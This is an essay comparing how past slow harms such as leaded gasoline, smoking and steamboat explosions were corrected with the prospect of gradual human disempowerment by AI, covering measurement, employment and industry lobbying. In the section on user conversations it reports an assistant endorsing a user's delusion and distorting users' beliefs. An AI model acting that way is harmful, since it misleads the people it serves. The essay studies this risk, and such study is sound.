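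The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones found the same pattern elsewhere. *Agendas and Instability* follows several American issues, including smoking and car safety, over long periods in which stability alternated with bursts of rapid change. They call this *punctuated equilibrium*, a term from evolutionary biology. As long as people see an issue as technical, a small group of specialists can handle it quietly in one agency or committee. If someone gets people to see it differently, other institutions take it up, which attracts still more attention. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes this as a shift from negative feedback, which keeps change slow, to positive feedback, which can make it very rapid.

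Road deaths fit this account well. For decades, officials blamed crashes on bad drivers, until Haddon and Nader presented crashes as a problem of car design. The burst of action on tobacco came later, and Baumgartner and Jones attribute most of it to legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others then copied.

Gradual adjustment usually followed a sudden change. The 1966 laws created an agency that added car standards and evaluated them for decades, and British councils cleared the smoke one district at a time. Incremental reform therefore seems to work mainly once a body has the authority to carry it out, and in these cases a sudden change often provided that authority.

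Several of these institutions also date from the same few years. Congress passed the road safety laws in 1966, the coal mine law in 1969, and the Clean Air Act and the workplace safety law in 1970. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in major companies fell from 58% in 1966 to 29% in 1972, according to a poll reported in The New York Review of Books. The American cases are thus not independent successes, and one unusually favorable political moment may have helped most of them.

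The American steamboat safety law of 1838 shows how badly a hurried law can work. In the early nineteenth century, captains raced each other for business, and boilers often exploded. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed the law that year. It required inspectors to check that boilers were safe and boats to carry "suitable" lifeboats, but it defined neither term. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and many people who understood boilers had a financial interest in building them.

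In July 1852 at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, which carried about 500 passengers and only two lifeboats and had been racing another boat. Congress passed a stricter law 33 days later. It specified boiler materials and required pressure tests and licenses for pilots and engineers, but it did not prohibit racing and left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which was grossly overloaded and had a badly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed an estimated 1,700 people. The 1852 law had already required proper maintenance, so a better rule about boilers would not have helped. In 1871 Congress set up a central Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors had to meet uniform qualifications and could limit the number of passengers.

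Congress never had to overhaul the system on that scale again, although this is weaker evidence of success than a measured fall in deaths would be. All three laws followed disasters with identifiable victims and an obvious cause. The biggest change between the first law and the third was in the institution that enforced them. Boiler technology also improved over those 33 years, so the change in enforcement may not explain all of the success.

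### Ozone and climate

Comparing similar problems that had different outcomes also helps show which conditions matter. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compares the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer with the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. In both cases, long-lasting emissions from many countries caused the harm, rich countries had emitted most of them, and no country could solve the problem alone. But emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than 95%, while greenhouse gas emissions kept rising and many countries were missing their targets when Sunstein wrote.

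The main ozone-depleting chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, which would lead to more skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, told the Senate that this was "purely speculative". American consumers nevertheless cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the EPA banned most aerosol uses.

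In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. DuPont endorsed international limits the following year, as work on substitutes progressed. Sunstein says its reasons remain unclear, but suggests that it wanted to protect its reputation and saw a chance to sell new products in which it had an advantage over foreign competitors. The earlier restrictions had given American companies a reason to develop these products and left them with less to lose. Britain, where the large CFC producer Imperial Chemical Industries had great influence, resisted limits for longer. The company later saw a commercial opportunity in substitutes too.

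Sunstein puts most weight on each country's own costs and benefits, especially those of the United States. EPA estimated that the ozone treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits. The estimated benefits were $1,373 billion even if no other country joined. For the climate treaty, an influential estimate put worldwide benefits at $96 billion and costs at $217 billion to $338 billion, and the United States expected to bear much of the cost. Europe was cautious about ozone regulation and keen on climate regulation, while the United States was the reverse, so general enthusiasm for environmental protection cannot explain either side's behavior.

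The comparison suggests that substitutes matter, as do companies that gain from reform. The evidence on shocks is less clear. The discovery of the ozone "hole" helped produce the treaty, and Sunstein thinks a similarly vivid event might be necessary for climate policy. But the American aerosol ban came seven years before that discovery, and smoking and leaded gasoline declined without a comparable shock.

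Replying to Sunstein, Magraw (2008) objects that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change, and that far more activities cause climate change than cause ozone loss. The second objection partly supports Sunstein's explanation, since replacing a few chemicals is much cheaper than replacing most of the world's energy supply. But the two problems then differ in scale as well as in substitutes and allies, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most, and Sunstein warns that there are "only two data points".

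### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is *necessary* if correction never happens without it, and a set of conditions is *sufficient* if correction always follows from it. A few cases can disprove such claims but cannot prove them. The cases in the table show that four conditions are not strictly necessary: identifiable victims, a substitute, weak or divided opposition, and a shocking event. Each might still make correction faster or more likely.

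The definition of a corrected harm also requires that the harm be at least partly measurable and reversible. Nobody could show that a harm's rate had halved without measuring it, and the rate could not halve if the harm were irreversible. Because every corrected harm meets these two conditions, readers cannot use the table to estimate how often slow harms in general meet them.

The three remaining conditions (a traceable cause, allies who gain and an independent institution) were each at least partly present in all five cases. This could easily be luck. If each condition were present in only 70% of corrected harms, independently of the others, there would be about a 17% chance that a given one appeared in all five cases and about a 42% chance that at least one of the three did.

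The uncorrected harms show that some combinations of conditions are not enough. Road deaths in poorer countries can be measured, and they have identifiable victims and an obvious cause. Seat belts and helmets are available and work at once, yet the deaths have hardly fallen, perhaps because many of these countries lack an institution with the money and power to enforce safety rules. An institution is also not enough if it measures badly. Newfoundland's cod fishery had a regulator, but the regulator's estimates of the stock were wrong.

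Changes within a single case are probably the best evidence, because much else stays the same. Refiners could have used alcohol instead of lead in 1925, but they kept using lead until carmakers needed unleaded fuel and a regulator could require it. Steamboat passengers had safety laws from 1838 but no central inspection service until 1871. Both cases suggest that an institution able to enforce its rules matters a great deal, and the lead and ozone cases suggest that it succeeds sooner when some powerful companies also want the change. Nine conditions that can each be present or absent make 512 combinations, and a dozen or so cases cannot show which combinations would be enough for correction.

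## Comparing AI: could the loss be measured and traced?

For all five corrected harms, people could eventually count the outcome and at least partly trace the cause. Gradual disempowerment is harder to measure and to trace. A coroner and an employer might argue over who was to blame for a fatal accident, but they agreed that the man was dead. If a government takes most of its advice from AI systems, people can disagree about whether its citizens have lost anything.

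### What would have to be measured

Influence is how much people's wishes affect what happens. To measure its loss, researchers would need to know what people want, what institutions do, and what the institutions would have done if people had wanted something else. The last is a counterfactual, so researchers can't observe it directly. Suppose an AI system has drafted a city's budget for ten years and the council has approved it every time. The council may be satisfied, or it may no longer employ anyone who could write a different budget. The records look the same in both cases until the council tries to change something. The loss could therefore have a long latency. People might hand over decisions in one decade and discover only in the next that they can't take them back.

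Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Most of them would be difficult to interpret:

| Area | Proposed indicator | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labor and capital | National accounts have no such category |
| Economy | Share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make | A manager may approve a decision without really making it |
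| Economy | Spending by AI systems without human supervision | Mostly visible only to the companies involved |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that humans mainly create | Writers may not disclose that they used AI |
| Culture | How common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are | Some people may benefit from them |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it | Laws can become more complex for other reasons |
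| Politics | AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Security forces keep much of this secret |

AI's share of GDP sounds like the simplest of these to measure, but it is hard to measure because the national accounts don't show how much of the work AI systems did. Suppose a law firm stops paying a junior lawyer $100,000 a year and spends $20,000 on AI subscriptions instead. Statisticians will record $100,000 less in wages at the law firm. The $20,000 becomes wages and profits at an AI company, and the other $80,000 becomes profit for the law firm or lower bills for its clients.

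The share of decisions made by AI is even harder to measure. If a bank manager approves 995 of the 1,000 loans that an AI system recommends, the system may be very good or the manager may have stopped checking. Ordinary records would not show which, but the bank could find out by slipping in some bad recommendations and seeing how many the manager catches.

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that growth could hide the loss. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and workers receive $60 billion of it. If output then triples while labor's share falls to 25%, workers receive $75 billion. Their income has risen by 25%, but their share of the economy has fallen by more than half. As with road deaths, whether things seem to be getting better or worse depends on the divisor.

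They admit the deeper problem that researchers often lack external reference points for judging how well a society serves its people. Patterson could compare modern lead levels with preindustrial ones, but there is no society that fully follows its citizens' wishes to use as a baseline. An indicator can show that something has changed since 2022 without showing how much influence people had to begin with, or how much they can safely lose. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists finding such thresholds as an open research question. Even for the narrower case of armed forces, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says researchers need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, though it suggests that long-term tracking might eventually detect the problem before its worst effects occur.

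### Counting who can settle a decision

In a RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) find no widely accepted metrics for this kind of loss and propose three. They draw on social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, and *minimal* if it would stop being decisive after losing any member. The metrics describe how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

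Suppose a committee of five decides by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace the human members.

| AI members | Human-only coalitions | Mixed coalitions | AI-only coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Replacing the first human with an AI removes six of the ten human-only coalitions, although four of the five members are still human. After the third replacement, the humans can no longer decide anything by themselves, and the AI members can outvote them. This kind of loss can speed up or cross a threshold even when the number of AI members rises steadily.

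Counting members would still miss one route that Moon and Boudreaux describe, in which an AI system controls which options people can choose from. If the system narrows 200 proposals to three before five humans vote, the committee looks entirely human. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments and organizations track deciding coalitions over time. That would require finding out who can actually decide matters inside each organization, which is much harder than counting members.

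*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, instead proposes a measure of the power that various groups have to shape AI. AI companies could score far above the public on such a measure even if no AI system had replaced a human decision-maker.

### Conversations in which people cede judgment

Some researchers have begun to measure what happens to individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

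They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, since someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with a GPS device.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly rated the *potential* for each kind of disempowerment. One AI model filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. A stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Asking whether to send a message now would be mild, while handing over many decisions in different parts of life would be severe.

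The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example when Claude endorsed a user's delusion that they were being followed. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this. The problems were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

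Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had done something they regretted, such as sending a message Claude had written. These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret following advice don't go back and tell the assistant.

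The ratings are also approximate. The stronger model's rating was within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" rating from one and a "severe" rating from the other counts as agreement. The initial filter missed slightly more than a tenth of the moderate and severe cases.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was lower when they later regretted an action, but higher than usual when they had adopted a false belief. This weakens the premise that slowness gives people time to notice harm, because the people Claude had misled tended to be pleased with the conversation.

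Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within individual subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't be the whole explanation. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As Claude makes fewer simple mistakes, fewer users will complain about them, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample.

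Even a reliable trend would be weak evidence about people's influence over society. A person could hold accurate beliefs, act on their own values and still have no say in an economy that AI systems run. Sharma and colleagues describe the loss discussed in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and structural than the one they measured. They also rated each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person who relied on Claude a little more each month.

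### Young workers

Employment figures capture one source of influence, since workers can bargain, strike or refuse an order only while an employer needs them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyzed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in the other three fifths had grown by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

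Their summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), says that the data cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused. The gap remains after excluding technology companies and controlling for interest rates and remote work. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, as one would expect if AI were responsible. But it shrinks after accounting for education, part of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the payroll records do.

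*Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in hiring in France. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

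These findings can be reconciled. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and 200 join and 200 leave each year. If hiring falls by 28%, 144 people join each year. If departures also fall to 144, the company still has 1,000 employees, but it turns away 56 applicants a year whom it would previously have hired. A study of total employment would therefore miss the large change that a study of young applicants would find.

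Other European evidence is more reassuring. In a survey of euro-area companies reported by Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service companies that use AI more tend to expect faster employment growth. This may be because AI helps them expand, or because growing companies have more money to spend on AI.

Employers' explanations for job cuts don't reliably show whether AI was the cause. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, finds that some companies cite AI as a cover for layoffs they are making for other reasons. It concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. AI's role in job losses is therefore only partly traceable, even though governments have counted jobs for generations.

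Employment is also an imperfect measure of influence. An official who spends the day approving an AI system's decisions is still employed, and someone who loses a job can still vote. The decline in hiring may matter more later on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on practical knowledge learned on the job. If companies hire fewer beginners now, they may have fewer people in fifteen years who know enough to tell when an AI system is wrong, a loss that today's employment figures could not show.

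### Cars and social media

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why companies and regulators made transport safer than social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. In October 2023, for example, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks later.

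Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms have done. A teenager who becomes depressed may use four apps, sleep badly and be unhappy at school. Even if one of the apps made things worse, the family can't easily show which one, so its owner has less reason to change it.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards. The car's part in road deaths was not obvious either until researchers such as Haddon drew attention to it. Better research might also make some of the harm from social media or AI easier to trace.

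AI will probably cause harms of both kinds. A medical system that recommends the wrong dose is like a car with bad brakes. A slow loss of influence is more like social media, because it would come from thousands of products and millions of separate decisions to use them, most of which would be sensible on their own. Correcting the first kind of harm could hasten the second, since people will delegate more to a system that makes fewer visible mistakes.

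### Low doses and contested measurements

Bogen (2026), in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, compares AI to PFAS and other substances that do harm at low doses over many years. She writes about cumulative harm from AI in general, rather than gradual disempowerment. She expects that it will almost certainly be impossible to identify the individuals harmed. An applicant rejected by an automated system is an obvious victim, but if the system always ranks certain applicants a little lower, the harm is visible only in statistics about the group.

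The same was largely true of smoking, city smoke and leaded gasoline, so this does not rule out correction. But reformers would need good evidence about populations, and Bogen expects people to dispute it for decades.

Much of the fight over chemicals concerns the *dose-response relationship*, or how the risk changes with the amount of exposure. Suppose a high dose harms 10 in every 1,000 people, and 100 million people receive a hundredth of that dose. If risk is proportional to dose, the low dose harms 1 in every 10,000, or 10,000 people. If exposure is harmless below some threshold and the low dose falls below it, nobody is harmed. The effect may be too small for any study to show which assumption is right, so regulators have to choose one. In the 1970s and early 1980s, American agencies using different assumptions reached very different estimates from the same studies.

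In 1983 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences advised agencies to keep the scientific assessment of a risk separate from the decision about what to do about it. Bogen argues that AI companies blur the two when they choose the tests that show a model is ready for release. She also describes how a government can change the conclusion of a risk assessment by changing its assumptions. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk, and according to Bogen the order cited no supporting evidence.

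Even the dose is undefined for human influence. It might be the hours people spend with AI systems, the share of decisions they delegate to AI, or the importance of those decisions. Nobody knows whether a ministry that delegates 5% of its decisions to AI loses a little accountability or none.

Bogen acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The number of chemicals to regulate is limited, whereas developers keep releasing and altering AI models, and small changes can make a model much more or less safe. Restricting systems that produce text also raises questions of free expression. Disempowerment is also harder to establish than chemical harm. Laboratories can measure PFAS in blood, and everybody agrees that cancer is bad, whereas many people will regard handing a decision to a better-informed system as a benefit.

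Regulators can also use the need for better measurement as an excuse to delay. Bogen cites Ralph Nader's complaint that ever more refined risk assessment could let them indefinitely put off acting on harms that were already obvious to the people suffering them.

### Records and early warnings

Digital activity leaves records by default, which makes a reasonable case for optimism. Eastman's investigators had to find the families of Pittsburgh's dead one by one, while Sharma and colleagues could use software to rate a week of conversations. Americans had been burning leaded gasoline for more than fifty years before a national survey measured the lead in their blood. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their first results on young workers less than three years after ChatGPT came out, and plan to update the main ones every month. Laws, court rulings and company records from before 2022 also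 provide a partial baseline, because AI systems did little of this work then.

The warnings about AI have also come early. Kulveit and colleagues published theirs in 2025, while people still did most of the work and made most of the decisions. By October 2026, CBS News had brought the idea to a mainstream audience with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. By contrast, smoking had been common among men for decades before researchers warned about lung cancer.

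Early warnings about leaded gasoline were not enough, though, because its makers then paid for nearly all the research on its dangers. AI companies likewise hold most of the records that would reveal a loss of influence. Anthropic has published its rating instructions so that others can repeat the study, but an outside team would need a company's permission to read its conversations. If companies delete conversations in the meantime, later studies can't use them as a baseline.

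## Comparing AI: could the loss be opposed and reversed?

Good records help only if people can still act on them. In February 1969, about 40,000 coal miners in West Virginia stopped work until the state passed a law compensating victims of black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust. The strike worked because the mine owners could not dig coal without the miners. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would take away such leverage, so that people who noticed their loss of influence could do little about it.

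### How institutions could stop needing people

The mechanism depends on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and some consent, and companies need workers and customers. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," says David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He argues that democracy spread through competition rather than moral enlightenment, because countries that schooled their people and gave them a say in government ended up with stronger armies and richer economies.

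The rest of the argument goes in steps:

1. AI systems come to do more and more jobs better or more cheaply than people. A company that keeps people in those jobs loses business to one that doesn't, and governments feel similar pressure from rival states.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so governments get more of their revenue from AI and its owners. AI also takes over administrative, police and military work, and there are fewer officials and soldiers who could refuse an order.
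3. Governments and companies then have less to lose by neglecting people. Laws and habits may keep them responsive for a while.
4. Losses in one area make the others worse. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and for media that make delegation seem normal. Voters who are used to delegation object less when governments do more of it, and looser rules let companies replace more workers.

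A hypothetical budget illustrates the second step. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion, with $60 billion going to wages and $40 billion to profits, and the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. It collects $26 billion, 69% of it from workers. If output triples and wages fall to a quarter of output, revenue rises to $67.5 billion, but only a third of it comes from workers, so the government depends much less on whether people have jobs.

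*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to rentier states, which get their revenue from oil rather than from their citizens' labor. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both countries provide extensive public services but give citizens little say in government, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

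Norway is a more hopeful case. It struck oil in 1969 and is still a democracy, probably in part because it already was one. But Norwegians still do most of the country's work and staff its government, so Norway tests only part of the mechanism. Governments also spend heavily on retired people, who mostly vote but don't work. So voting can evidently protect people whose labor isn't needed, as long as elections really decide who governs.

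### What the earlier harms left intact

Smoking killed millions of Americans, but it did not take away the vote or the courts. The other four corrected harms did not either, and people could still vote, strike, sue and publish as each harm grew. As London's air got worse, Parliament had more reason to act and remained just as able to do so.

Disempowerment could give people more reason to object while leaving them less able to do anything about it. Suppose the pressure for reform equals the share of people who object multiplied by the leverage each of them has. If the share rises from 10% to 40% while leverage falls by 80%, the pressure falls by 20%.

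*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists consumer choice, strikes, reputational pressure and lawsuits as the checks people have on companies. These checks would probably weaken at different rates. A strike fails once the employer can do without the strikers, but a boycott can work as long as customers have money and somewhere else to spend it.

People can already sue over some harms from AI. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in 2025 over his death, which harmed them directly. But American federal courts generally refuse to hear complaints about an injury that everyone shares equally, so a citizen who has lost a little influence along with everyone else may have no case.

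### Regulation has ended dangerous races before

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition of this kind is an old problem with a known solution. American garment makers, meatpackers, steamboat owners, mining companies and early aviation companies were all able to cut corners on safety because the costs fell on workers and customers, who had trouble judging the danger. Companies stopped competing this way once regulation made them bear those costs.

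They think self-driving cars show the same thing. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind after losing its license.

This is good evidence that regulators and markets can reward safety. But the safest cars in the group, Waymo's, have no driver. A regulator could penalize Cruise for an injured pedestrian, but there is no similar penalty for a company whose AI does a person's job well. So making AI safe could leave fewer people with a role.

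Narayanan and Kapoor's better reply is that people's jobs will increasingly consist of directing and controlling AI systems. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs to having a person approve every decision, because usually that person starts approving everything without real scrutiny or the company loses to a less careful rival.

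If they are right, companies will go on needing people and the mechanism will stop at its first step. That depends on their prediction that in most fields AI won't do much better than people who use AI. They accept that chess is already an exception. The prediction looks less likely to hold now that OpenAI says agents can do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. Even if it does hold, people might stay in control but in far smaller numbers, with a hundred auditors, for example, supervising systems that do the work of ten thousand clerks.

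### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička thinks a quiet slide into disempowerment is implausible because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has begun too, from hunger strikes to union contracts. Many of the workers it threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize. He also expects people whose income depends on AI to form a bloc to defend it.

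His history is less reassuring about who would win. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Workers made larger gains later, through unions and the vote, when factories depended on them. Hollywood's screenwriters, whom the studios still needed to write scripts, won contractual limits on AI in 2023 after striking for almost five months. Resistance seems to work best while the people resisting are hard to replace, so resisting early matters a great deal.

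Jedlička warns against survivorship bias, and he accepts that a failed uprising could entrench the existing order and that people could lose control permanently. More encouragingly, he argues that the European Union's labor protections and China's party control make it unlikely that both will adopt AI in the same way as the United States. A country that kept people in more roles would preserve skills and give others an example to copy, unless it fell so far behind economically or militarily that it felt forced to automate those roles too.

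### Whether anyone would stay in control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear but argues that people would keep some economic power, because they would still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems earned wages, competition between copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Audiences with money would still influence culture. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and agree to prevent it.

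The author therefore expects extreme concentration of power rather than universal disempowerment. The author guesses that, if developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, universal disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims.

Kulveit answers in a comment below the notes that people can formally own something without really controlling it. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects Britain's taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend them. Property also depends on the state to enforce it. Another commenter adds that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

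A third points out that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This is a fair correction, and it makes the example a better fit for Jedlička's expectation of open conflict than for gradual drift.

For most people, this dispute matters less than it seems. The richest tenth of American households own roughly nine tenths of all shares, so if income came only from capital, a large majority would lose most of their economic leverage in either scenario. The remaining owners might be able to reverse the change, but they would have little reason to, and they might not agree on anything. In the strongest version of the opposing case in the notes, about 20 companies and several rival blocs compete, and no country lets another inspect its AI closely enough to trust its promises. The author found this version more convincing than expected, though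 still unlikely.

### AI companies in the 2026 elections

The AI industry has the money and the motive to oppose reform. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, and can recover that money only if customers use a great deal of AI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections. Some of the money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and some to groups that don't disclose their donors.

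Spending on lobbying is smaller but growing. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links that quarter's rise in spending to the prospect of tighter regulation.

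The election money had mixed results. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs that aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. Its rival, Public First, favors regulation and has received money from Anthropic. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who lost. Bores had written an AI regulation bill in New York.

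*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a backlash from both parties had made the AI super PACs change tactics by October. Most of the Republicans they backed then lost in November, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Those candidates might have lost anyway, but the result shows that a rich industry cannot yet simply buy an election and that the ordinary means of opposing it still work.

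### Why the split over lead was more useful

Some AI companies ask for regulation. Lehane of OpenAI has called for action before the policy window closes. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed a California law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The next month David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape rules to benefit themselves.

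Whether a rule addresses the harm matters more than whether its supporters are self-interested. Large refiners supported strict lead limits partly because they didn't want to help competitors who had invested less, and the limits still benefited children. With AI, safety plans and incident reports may help prevent accidents, but they would do little to stop customers from replacing people.

The split within the lead industry was also more useful to reformers. General Motors needed unleaded gasoline for its catalytic converters, so it gained when refiners used less lead. AI companies disagree about testing, liability and state laws, but all of them earn more when customers delegate more to AI. No company of comparable size has a product that depends on people staying in charge.

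Weaker allies exist, including unions and licensed professions such as medicine and law. Insurers might charge less to cover a decision that a competent person has checked. A law aimed at another problem could create stronger allies, as the Clean Air Act did. For example, a law requiring companies to name a person liable for each important decision would give them a reason to employ people who understood those decisions.

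Treasuries could help too, since they lose revenue from income and payroll taxes when wages fall. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing AI use, and argues that such laws must pass before governments lose the incentive to look after citizens. But a treasury that relied on the tax would also lose money whenever people used less AI. Cigarette taxes create a similar problem, but smoking doesn't weaken citizens' political influence the way AI use might.

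### Substitutes, institutions and the way back

People are the obvious substitute for AI, but returning to them gets harder over time. If a tax office replaces its 500 clerks with AI and wants human decisions again 15 years later, it has to find people who know the work, train them and pay their wages while other offices save money by using AI. Agrol, an alcohol fuel that competed with leaded gasoline, disappeared in much the same way, and engineers later had to rediscover it. A better substitute might be AI that advises people and leaves them enough practice to stay able to disagree with it.

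Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* compares AI to plastic, which manufacturers put into so many products that removing it would now disrupt daily life. American law on plastic is a patchwork, and the national strategy on plastic pollution is not binding. The essay also reports that almost 65% of Americans don't recognize when they are using AI, which makes it hard for them to boycott it.

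Independent institutions are currently in better shape. American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens. But Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in another Knight First Amendment Institute essay, concede that decades of added veto points and procedures have made it hard for the American state to act. They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures with broad support, such as transparency and auditing. They still prefer repairing ordinary policymaking to giving the executive emergency powers, though they are writing mainly about misuse of AI.

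Institutions could also lose their independence without anyone abolishing them. If a regulator uses a company's AI to review that company's products, the regulator depends on the company for its judgment, much as the government once depended on Ethyl's scientists. Democracies that decline recover only about 40% to 50% of the time, partly because their courts and agencies have been damaged.

One precaution is to put a time limit on delegating decisions to AI. *The Digital Gorilla* suggests sunset clauses that automatically end emergency AI systems, and review boards with the power to revoke them. A sunset clause returns decisions to people unless officials choose to renew the system, but this works only if people still know how to make those decisions.

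### Years against decades

Except for city smoke, the corrected harms took 41 to 69 years to fall by half after the first credible warning. If Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper counts as that warning for AI, a correction at the same pace would arrive between 2066 and 2094.

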